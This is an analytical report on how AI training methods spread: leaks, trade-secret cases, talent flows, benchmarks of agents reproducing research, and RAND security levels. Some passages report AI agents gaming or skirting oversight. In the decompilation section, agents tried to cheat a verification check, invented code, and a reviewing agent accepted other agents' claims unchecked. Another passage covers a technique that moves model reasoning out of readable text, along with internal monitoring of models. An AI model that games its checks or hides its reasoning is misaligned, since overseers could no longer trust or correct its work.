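A particular secret can lose its value while a researcher waits a year to join a new employer. Outsiders matched several unexplained results in four or five months. Tacit knowledge lasts longer, and someone who has spent years finding out why large training runs fail will still be useful after a year away from work.

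### DeepSeek's home-trained researchers

DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in competition mathematics without any known recruits from OpenAI. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people behind five DeepSeek papers, from its first language model to R1. They used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers and their authors' institutions. The five papers credited 223 people, 201 of whom had known affiliations.

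| Affiliations over the author's career | Authors | Share of 201 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one Chinese institution | 197 | 98% |
| Only Chinese institutions | 111 | 55% |
| At least one US institution | 49 | 24% |
| US institutions for five years or more | 9 | 4% |

Of the 49 authors with a US affiliation, 31 had it for only one year. The US institutions were mostly universities. Google and Intel had one author each, and no author listed OpenAI or Anthropic. But an author who worked at a closed laboratory without publishing there would not show up.

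DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than press coverage had suggested. Zegart and Johnston found that the 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers they studied had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the researchers credited on OpenAI's o1 report. Four researchers who led DeepSeek's work on a coding model in June 2024 were also core contributors to R1 seven months later. DeepSeek could therefore build its own tacit knowledge from one project to the next.

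Some career records look wrong. The list of US institutions includes a children's hospital, a cancer centre and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, which are unlikely former employers for people who build language models. The study also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although public biographies describe a career spent in China. OpenAlex probably confused some researchers with others of the same name. Such errors would tend to add false foreign affiliations, so the true share trained entirely in China may be higher than 55%.

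Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States is failing to keep the Chinese researchers it trains, since only seven of the 49 went from China to the US and stayed. Their sample can't show this because they chose people who had written papers for a Chinese company, which left out nearly everyone who stayed in America to work for an American one. Epoch AI says that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there.

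The study is better evidence that a team trained mostly in its home country can get close to the frontier, at least when other companies have shown that a result is possible and much of the research is public. DeepSeek's researchers could read Google's papers on the Transformer and OpenAI's on scaling without working for either company.

### Leaks of weights, code and methods

The best-known leaks differ in what they gave to outsiders.

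| Leak | What got out | Time since creation or release | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights | About a week after Meta announced the model | Hobbyists ran and modified it |
| GPT-4's design, July 2023 | Reported architecture and training details | About 11 months after training | None confirmed |
| OpenAI's Strawberry project, July 2024 | A hint about the method | Unknown, but two months before the release of o1-preview | None confirmed |
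| Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code | With the release of a new version | Programmers copied and rewrote it |

Meta had given LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers, but someone posted them online in early March 2023. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran the model on an ordinary laptop. The leak gave people a model they couldn't have afforded to train, but it revealed little about Meta's methods, most of which were already in its paper.

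Leaked weights can also reveal a model's design, because the file shows the number and shape of its layers. The weights don't reveal the training data or the order in which the developer used it. In January 2024 someone posted the weights of an older Mistral model, and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that the company had built it by retraining Llama 2.

In July 2023 SemiAnalysis published leaked details of GPT-4's methods. It reported that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, trained on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI has never confirmed this. Mistral released a strong mixture-of-experts model that December, but it didn't need a leak to think of using the technique, because Google had been publishing research on such models for years.

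Press reports about OpenAI's reasoning work were vaguer. After the first stories about Q*, Reuters reported in July 2024 on a project called Strawberry. One source compared it with a published Stanford method in which a model trains on its own successful reasoning. That was a useful clue, but other rumours suggested different methods, and DeepSeek still spent time on two approaches that didn't work. A few correct details in a leak may be hard to pick out among the wrong ones.

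On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about half a million lines of source code for Claude Code, a program that lets its models work on a user's files. Programmers copied the code within hours and began rewriting it in other languages. They could see how Anthropic gave its models instructions and tools, and this kind of engineering improves what a model can do. But the code contained no model weights and didn't show how Anthropic trains its models.

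### What trade-secret law protects

Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, sets out the American rules. A trade secret is information that meets these conditions:

- It has actual or potential economic value.
- People who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.
- Its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

Algorithms, software and research findings can all qualify as trade secrets. The protection has no time limit, whereas a patent lasts 20 years. But it is much weaker in another way, because the owner of a trade secret, unlike a patent holder, can't stop someone who invents the same thing independently. Sprankling notes that anyone may also work out the secret by studying a product (reverse engineering). The owner loses protection altogether once the secret becomes generally known.

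Trade-secret law therefore does not stop two of the main ways methods spread. If DeepSeek found o1's training method through its own experiments, OpenAI could not invoke trade-secret law to stop DeepSeek from using it. Contracts can add restrictions, such as a ban on training models with a product's outputs, but they bind only the people who agree to them.

AI may further narrow trade secret protection. Courts decide whether information is readily ascertainable partly by asking how much time, effort and money it would take to obtain. Sprankling argues that they will eventually have to consider what an AI system could find out, as well as what a person could. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), the lawyer Avery Williams contrasts "a guy coding in his basement using Claude" with a team of scientists using a specially adapted model.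 If the man in the basement can find the information, its owner will struggle to call it a secret, but the team's success would be much weaker evidence that it was readily ascertainable. As of March 2026, courts had not settled where to draw the line between such cases.

### xAI's lawsuits

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken confidential files about its Grok chatbot before moving to OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that several former employees had taken secrets, including source code, to their new jobs there.

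Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI revise its complaint. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026), she found that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the employees to take anything. In June she permanently dismissed the revised complaint. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to share confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so.

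Lin also held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). That holding matters more for the spread of algorithms than the suit's outcome does, because such conversations are an obvious way for know-how to spread. In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*, Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer, explains that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used its secrets. A company can search its own records for copied files, but it has no easy way to find out what a former employee told a rival.

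The dismissals show that a company can lose staff to a competitor, suspect them of taking secrets, and still have no case against the competitor. They don't establish whether any of xAI's methods reached OpenAI.

### Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft from an AI company involved computing infrastructure. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the pages covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, the network hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

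These files could have helped someone build a data centre for training large models, but they did not explain how to make a better learning algorithm. To use the chip designs, a company would also have needed a manufacturer able to produce the chips.

In mid-2022 Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 was setting up another, Zhisuan. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) reports that Ding pitched to investors at an event in Beijing in November 2023. Ding told potential investors that copying and modifying Google's technology would make it possible to build an AI supercomputer. The Justice Department's account of the trial does not mention such a supercomputer being built.

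Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, 22 months after the thefts began. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August but upheld the others. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China "were affiliated with the government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He thought the evidence showed only that Ding had come to want to make money from the Chinese government.

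The sentence was light compared with the maximum of ten years for each theft count. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Chhabria gave Ding one day less than a year in prison, ordered almost $190,000 in restitution and imposed a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says that the government then, in October, sanctioned Ding's backers: Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three funds or partnerships linked to it.

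Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still continued for almost a year at a company with far more security experience than most AI start-ups. A more careful thief working for a government might never appear in a court record.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for treating algorithms as national secrets in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that the leading companies had already stopped publishing their advances, and he expected American laboratories to be years ahead of Chinese ones if they kept their methods secret.

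He estimated the value of the secrets from the rate of algorithmic progress. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 each year, a developer with two years of unshared progress would need a tenth of the compute, and one with four years would need a hundredth. He compared this with US export controls on chips, which he thought might raise Chinese companies' compute costs about threefold. He thought it made little sense to impose those controls while letting algorithms of similar value leak.

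Aschenbrenner thought security at the laboratories was very poor, because thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and researchers talked about their work at parties. He had also heard from friends that ByteDance emailed almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them jobs. But he believed only dozens of people needed the details of a typical breakthrough, and that companies could protect a group that small. He gave the example of quantitative trading firms, which keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give away the essentials in an hour.

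Situational Awareness also uses a case from the Second World War. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements showing that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite wouldn't work, so the German project turned to heavy water. Situational Awareness treats this episode as decisive, though historians disagree about how much it mattered. The case still shows that secrecy can hurt rivals by leaving their mistakes uncorrected.

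A thief who gets documents may still lack the tacit knowledge needed to use them. The OpenFold3 team struggled to match AlphaFold 3 even with a detailed description of it, and Cottier expected inexperienced teams to waste much more compute than expert ones. This is less of an obstacle for a company that hires the people who developed a method, because it gets their know-how too. Aschenbrenner was as worried about recruitment as about theft.

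The other objection, from Epoch AI, is that copying probably couldn't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because leaders can copy followers too. Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a rival and secret methods that are ten times as efficient, which gives it a hundredfold advantage in effective compute. If the leader's effective compute grows 40-fold a year, the rival is 15 months behind. Stealing all the methods would cut the gap to 7.5 months. Epoch AI's view that the thief would stay behind is therefore compatible with Aschenbrenner's claim that the theft is worth as much as a cluster ten times larger.

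A single theft also loses value with time. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, a tenfold advantage equals two years of the leader's work, so a rival that steals the leader's methods but can't improve on them will be just as far behind again two years later. Someone with continuing access, such as a spy on the staff, can keep up with new methods. But if a breakthrough made training cheap enough for almost anyone, one theft might be enough, because a lack of compute would no longer limit the thief.

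Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for human-level AI to China within 12 to 24 months, or by about mid-2026. DeepSeek released R1 well within that period, but DeepSeek's published work and OpenAI's announcement explain most of what DeepSeek achieved without theft. No public evidence shows that China obtained a major training method by espionage. This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because Situational Awareness argues that investigators caught Ding only after he drew attention by launching start-ups in China.

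## Tests of whether AI agents can reproduce or rediscover research

People did most of the work of reproducing AlphaFold 2, GPT-3 and o1. AI agents can now do a large part of that work, so catch-up times from 2021 or 2024 probably overestimate how long developers will take to reproduce the next breakthrough. Agents have become very good at writing code for a method that someone has described to them, but they are much weaker at finding the method themselves.

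### Rebuilding a method from its paper

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, tested whether agents could rebuild 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference.

1. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors. It can browse the web but can't use the authors' code.
2. It has up to 12 hours and one graphics chip to write a program that repeats the paper's experiments.
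3. The testers run that program on a fresh computer.
4. A language model grades the result against a checklist that the testers wrote with one of the paper's authors. The 20 checklists contain 8,316 items, which cover the code, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the main test, with 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% when the testers prevented it from ending its run early. The testers also recruited machine learning PhD students and graduates. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first but improved little after the first hour.

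Those scores are now far out of date. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reported 93.0% for its Qwen3.8-Max and 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen used a shorter version of PaperBench in which the grader reads the code but nobody runs it, so these results should be compared with the 43.4% that o1 scored on that version in 2025.

Some of the rise may come from changes in the test, because Qwen used a different grading model and agent program. Newer models may also have trained on the original code, which is online for almost all 20 papers. But Qwen's previous model, Qwen3.7-Max, scored only 64.8% in the same comparison, so much of the improvement is probably real. It is less certain how well the finished programs work, because in the 2025 tests o1's scores for code alone were only weakly correlated with its scores on the full test.

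Agents can also find mistakes in research code. OpenAI tested its models on 41 problems from its own research, mostly bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved 78%. Bugs like these slowed the OpenFold3 team.

### Reproduction with and without hints

A follower that has read about a method has a large advantage over one that has to discover it. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, using a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible. In less than a year, contestants cut the training time on eight H100 chips from 45 minutes to under 3. The contest also produced the Muon optimizer.

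For each of 19 records, the researchers gave an agent the previous record-holder's code and asked it to make training faster. They sometimes added a hint about how the next record-holder had done it. An agent's score was the share of the human improvement that it recovered:

(old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9.5, it recovered 25% of the improvement. The results below are for OpenAI's o3-mini, which generally did best when it had hints. The ranges cover five ways of organising the agent's search for a solution.

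| Hint | Share of the improvement recovered |
|---|---|
| None | Under 20% |
| Short paper describing the change | 12–25% |
| Plain description of the change | 16–26% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| All three | 24–46% |

The results with hints are evidence about how long developers take to catch up after a method becomes public. Those without hints are closer to independent rediscovery, because the agent has to find an improvement itself. It gets full credit for a different method that saves as much time, just as a competitor could eliminate the lead a secret method gives its owner by matching the savings another way.

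Giving o3-mini pseudocode at least doubled the share it recovered, while giving it only a paper-like description helped little. An early-2025 agent would therefore have gained much more from stolen step-by-step instructions than from an overheard summary, although an expert could do more with the summary than the agent could.

Even the agents without hints had advantages that a real rival might lack. They started from the latest record and knew exactly what to improve. Many of the solutions may also have been in their training data. But runs lasted only about ten hours on average, and a company could make many more attempts.

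Agents did much worse when they had to build on their own earlier work. With all the hints, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. This is a serious problem for a follower using agents to copy a training recipe made up of many small improvements.

OpenAI now uses a related test in which an agent has one H100 chip and must find its own ways to speed up training. The score is the fraction of the original training time that the agent removes. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautions that success on a small model doesn't show that an agent can design and run frontier-scale training. The results can't be compared directly with those of Zhao and colleagues because the hardware and scoring differ.

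### Discoveries the model hasn't read about

A fair test of rediscovery needs a model that has never read about the discovery. One of the speedrunning records comes close to this because it used FlexAttention, a software tool released in August 2024, possibly after the training data for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 ended. The two models recovered only about a tenth of that record's speedup, and they did slightly worse when the researchers gave them FlexAttention's documentation.

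Later tests covered a wider range of research. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rediscover findings from recent machine-learning papers. The best agent scored below 50 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false findings, and results varied widely between runs. The agents used GPT-5-generation models, which several newer models have since overtaken.

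*MLS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on the harder task of inventing improvements to machine-learning methods that also work outside the problem where the agent found them. It has 140 tasks in 12 areas, and the paper reports a large gap in agents' ability to discover methods. Qwen lists scores on a smaller version alongside its PaperBench results.

| Model | PaperBench, code only | MLS-Bench-Lite |
|---|---|---|
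| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 | 46.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8 | 49.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8 | 31.7 |

The two tests have different scales, so a score of 90 on one can't be compared directly with a score of 45 on the other. The rankings are more informative. Qwen3.8-Max was the best of the five at rebuilding published methods but only fourth at improving on them, so a follower's agents could match the leader's at copying and still be worse at making discoveries. All these scores predate GPT-6 Astra.

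Agents have done better on some scientific problems where they can test an answer against data. In *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026), a team of agents rediscovered a formula for water waves from nearly 100 data points. It made no errors on 250 new points, while standard formula-fitting programs with 750 points never found the complete formula. The researchers also ran six agent set-ups with no hint, a true hint and a false one. The false hint is useful because rival developers often have to work from wrong rumours, as they did with o1.

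An agent can also predict results well without understanding them. In *EurekaBench* (2026), the strongest agents predicted observations about as accurately as human scientists but did much worse at drawing scientific insights from them. This weakness matters less to a company that only wants to cut training costs, since it can use a method before anyone understands why it works.

At least one AI agent has found a training improvement that a leading company then used. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. That is tiny compared with a tenfold breakthrough, but the method was new rather than recalled from someone else's work.

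### Commercial game code

The clearest sign that agents speed up copying outside the laboratory comes from video game decompilation, in which hobbyists rebuild a game's source code from the finished program. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced its closure on 15 October 2026. Its administrator said that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years, and that AI had sped up the work so much that it had broken the community.

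Lewis's assessment of coding agents changed within a year. In 2025, Lewis wrote in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* that relying only on an agent "won't get you far". By December, the blogger Willison had linked to a later post in which Lewis described Claude as unexpectedly effective.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using AI agents to reconstruct a 2009 shooter game. In the first month, three agents wrote code while a fourth reviewed it. They rebuilt about 80% of the game. It started up and loaded maps, and the code was easy to read, but much of the code was wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out other parts. The reviewing agent often accepted the others' explanations without comparing their code with the original.

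Heumann then added an automatic check so the agents could see whether each function matched the original. In such a check, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, the agent compiles its code with the original compiler and settings, and a program compares the result with the shipped game byte for byte. The agent can repeat this for hours without a person judging its work.

Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that after three months, 99% of the shooter's functions were present and 83% matched the original exactly. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them. The agents at first tried to cheat the check.

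Agents are only partly responsible for the wave of finished games. TechSpot points out that volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of them, and that the tools had improved. Hobbyists also choose their own projects and publicise the successes. However, a controlled test supports the trend. OpenAI gave its models 262 compiled programs made from 19 programs that were written privately, so the models could not have seen them in training. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

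### When a learning algorithm offers a similar check

An AI agent copying another developer's learning algorithm rarely has an exact original to check its work against. If the developer has released the model's weights and the code for running it, the agent can compare its own system with the original part by part, but it can't tell whether its training procedure is right until it trains a model. If the developer has announced only a score, the agent has to train a whole system to learn whether it has succeeded, and a low score doesn't show which part is wrong.

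An efficient general learning algorithm would be easier to check in one respect, because an agent could train a model on a small, fixed amount of text and measure how well it predicts new text. If the method worked at small scale, each test would take little compute, and a rival could run thousands without access to the discoverer's system.

A good check doesn't show an agent where to look. A game consists of thousands of functions that an agent can get right one at a time, but a new learning algorithm might need several unfamiliar ideas that bring no benefit until they are all in place. The speedrunning contest had an objective check that was easy to run, yet agents without hints recovered less than a fifth of the human improvements.

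### Faster followers and faster discoverers

Agents shorten some parts of a reproduction more than others. Meta's copy of GPT-3 took 78 days, including 33 for the final training run. If agents had cut the other 45 days by three quarters, the project would have taken about 44 days. Agents would save a much larger share of the time on a breakthrough that greatly reduced the compute needed for training. Companies could also start sooner. Meta waited about 16 months before it began, and a company is less likely to wait if a first attempt needs only a few agents instead of a team of engineers.

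The developer that discovers a method can also use agents, including ones it hasn't released. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing it publicly in September 2026. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated research intern he had wanted. A discoverer with better agents can keep improving its method while its rivals are still copying the first version. The size of this advantage depends on how much of the research agents can do.

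Agents may also make a secret easier to keep, because fewer people would need to know it. If agents did enough of the work that a project needed five people instead of 30, the chance that at least one of them joins a competitor within a year would fall from about two-thirds to about one in six, at the departure rates used earlier. However, the agents' logs would also contain the method, so the team would have to trust whoever can read them. OpenAI, for example, monitors everything its Astra models do with tools inside the company, including their written reasoning.

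During the secrecy period, followers can't use their agents to copy a method they don't know exists. But they can have the agents look for better methods, and may find the same one, as Anthropic and OpenAI may have done with the cryptographic weakness.

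## What keeping an algorithm secret requires

To keep a method secret, a company has to control its own staff, documents and conversations, and most of these controls make research harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the most detailed account of what this involves in their July 2026 study for RAND. They describe five levels of protection, from ordinary office security to rules like those at government sites that handle classified information.

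### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

A company can keep a model's weights on a few well-protected servers and forbid staff to copy them to a laptop, but it can't confine a training recipe this way because the recipe exists as code, design documents, chat messages and knowledge in people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect, since some of the most valuable ideas are very short.

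Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* in March 2025. "There are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code," he said. He was sure that people were trying to steal them, thought they might be succeeding, and wanted more help from the US government. The figure is plausible, since a company that spends $1 billion on training would save $100 million from a small change that made training 10% cheaper.

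Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain an insight without permission, 38 of which they took from an earlier RAND study of weights. They sort them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or exposed credentials
- undermining the access-control system
- bypassing the access-control system
- attacks specific to AI
- human intelligence (getting secrets from people)
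- gaining access to data or networks, including by surveillance
- gaining physical access to equipment
- attacks through suppliers

The experts consulted worried most about human intelligence gathering. They also thought that even an amateur could succeed with some attacks, such as those that use exposed passwords, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

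### Five levels of protection

Each level should stop a particular class of attacker and includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million |
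| 3 | Dishonest employee | Less money and expertise, but access from inside |
| 4 | Leading state hacking group, on a routine operation | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for several years, up to $1 billion |

From level 2 upwards, the main defence is compartmentalization. The company divides its secrets into groups and lets each employee see only what their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that has a secret recipe for cheaper training. A researcher who chooses the company's training data needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

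1. At level 1, the company has encrypted disks and secure logins, but any employee can open the recipe team's files. The researcher reads the whole recipe.
2. At level 2, teams share sensitive work only with people who need it. The researcher's manager asks the head of the recipe team, who sends a summary. Nothing enforces this except managers' judgement and habit.
3. At level 3, each group of secrets has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Someone on the recipe team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. Monitoring software logs the transfer and raises an alert, because these two teams have never exchanged material before.
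4. At level 4, two people must approve the request. Each team's files have separate encryption keys, and the researcher's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify its source if it leaked.
5. At level 5, the teams work in separate, shielded buildings, and the researcher doesn't know who is on the recipe team. The request goes through administrators who aren't cleared to see technical details. Two people write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it across on a storage device under a two-person rule.

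A thief who broke into the researcher's account would get the recipe at level 1 but only the summary at level 3. But at level 3 the researcher also waits longer for an answer and can't notice anything in the recipe that its authors thought too unimportant to put in the summary.

### Effects on research, hiring and travel

The first two levels cost little, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI companies may already meet them. Level 3 is similar to what security-conscious defence contractors do. Levels 4 and 5 would change people's daily work.

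| Level | Research | Staff | Travel and remote work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Little change, though teams share less at level 2 | Security training and exit procedures | Few restrictions |
| 3 | Formal approval to share secrets, no removable drives | Screening of new hires, software that looks for unusual behaviour | No personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Disconnected networks for sensitive work, two-person access to the most sensitive secrets | Reporting of relationships, compulsory holidays, reviews of social media and publications | Remote work only from approved fixed locations, strict rules on foreign travel |
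| 5 | One group of top secrets per person, in isolated buildings | Government clearance or similar vetting, possibly living on site | No remote work on secret methods, further travel limits |

Requiring security clearances could greatly reduce the number of people a company can hire. At level 5, the company would give access only to people cleared by one country, such as the United States, and would not routinely share secrets with foreign nationals. Some of its existing researchers might lose access to their own work.

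Secure buildings, vetting and separate suppliers for each group of secrets can take years to arrange and may require government help. Rivals may catch up within months, so a company that starts arranging these only after making a discovery could be too late.

Strict rules also limit how companies use AI agents in research. An assistant that can read all of a company's code might reveal one team's secrets to another. Fortune (2026) describes the same problem at intelligence agencies, where an assistant trained on everything would undermine the rule that analysts see only what they need. At level 4, a company would ban AI coding assistants that run outside its own systems. An AI developer can run its own models, but it would need a separate assistant for each group of secrets, trained without access to the others, and each would be less able to combine ideas across teams.

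### How much confidence the framework deserves

The five levels rest on expert judgement, and nobody has measured how often they would stop a real attack. Ten experts attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten others contributed remotely. They judged which attackers could carry out each attack and how well security measures would work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues turned these judgements into scores and adjusted the levels where the defences looked too weak or too strong. Only one of the 20 experts listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the group was better placed to judge attacks than to judge how the rules would affect research.

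The experts largely agreed about the first two levels. They disagreed about expensive physical protection, such as rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping. Most of those with an intelligence background thought it essential against foreign governments, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was worth the money. Even at level 5, the claim is only that a system "could plausibly" stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

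### What companies stopped publishing

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, left out the model's size and design, its training data and method, and the compute used. OpenAI gave competition and safety as the reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition mattered more at the time but that safety would become more important. He also said the company had been wrong to share its research so openly in its early years.

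Google DeepMind later restricted publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quotes the *Financial Times*, reports that the company holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper should come out. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer papers now. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocks some papers completely, including those with sensitive details of its Gemini models. According to TipRanks' *Google's DeepMind Tightens Research Release Amid AI Competition*, DeepMind replied that it still shares hundreds of papers a year, though it could do that and still hold back the few that matter most to competitors.

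Companies also hide their models' full reasoning, which stops rivals from training on it. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning. Anthropic still showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but three months later it switched to summaries of long reasoning with its Claude 4 models.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 indicators. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that Meta's fell from 60 to 31. Part of the drop comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that several indicators became stricter and that some of the 13 companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, were new. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and what happens after a model's release,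 according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The index covers much more than algorithms, so it only roughly indicates how many methods companies are hiding.

### Secrecy inside OpenAI

When OpenAI was developing o1, it already allowed staff on the project to discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which is based on *Financial Times* reporting, calls this practice "information tenting". OpenAI also introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. These measures resemble parts of RAND's levels 3 and 4, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fully meets either.

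OpenAI's secrecy rules made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). One person said that "you either had everything or nothing", though OpenAI later began giving more people access to the information they needed. These recollections are anonymous and don't show how much time the company lost.

OpenAI's secrecy has also conflicted with outside scrutiny. In September 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had made the model more efficient with a technique called recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, explains that with this technique some of the model's reasoning no longer appears as readable text. Safety researchers feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited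 the technique's use to keep the reasoning readable and would share more details later. Outside experts could raise these concerns before the release only because someone had revealed the technique.

A month later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*). Strict enforcement may keep methods secret, but it may also make employees more cautious about speaking to outside experts, even about safety.

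### When slower research is worth it

Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. If they can't see each other's work, they may miss useful combinations or repeat experiments that have already failed. This can slow research, as it did with GCHQ's work on public-key encryption.

Situational Awareness accepts that security slows progress but argues that it is worth the delay. A single company that accepted a 10% slowdown, for example, might fall behind its competitors. But Aschenbrenner thinks the United States would gain if every American company accepted it, because secret progress at 90% of full speed would give the country a bigger advantage than faster progress that foreign rivals steal at once. He also expects the government to demand strict security eventually, and thinks companies would lose less time by introducing it gradually.

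The argument depends on where rivals get their methods. Suppose a rival learns everything from the leader, five months late. If security slows the leader by 10%, the leader has to keep its methods secret for about 5.6 months to stay equally far ahead. If security halves the leader's speed, it has to keep them secret for ten months.

A leader that slows down by 10% loses 1.2 months of its lead each year to a rival that makes its own discoveries at the leader's former pace, however well the leader guards its secrets. If the leader slows down by half, it loses six months a year, and a one-year lead is gone in two years. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Brass-Gershovich and colleagues measure how much security slows a company down, so it isn't clear which level of security would give a company the longest lead.

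### What hiring, fundraising and sales reveal

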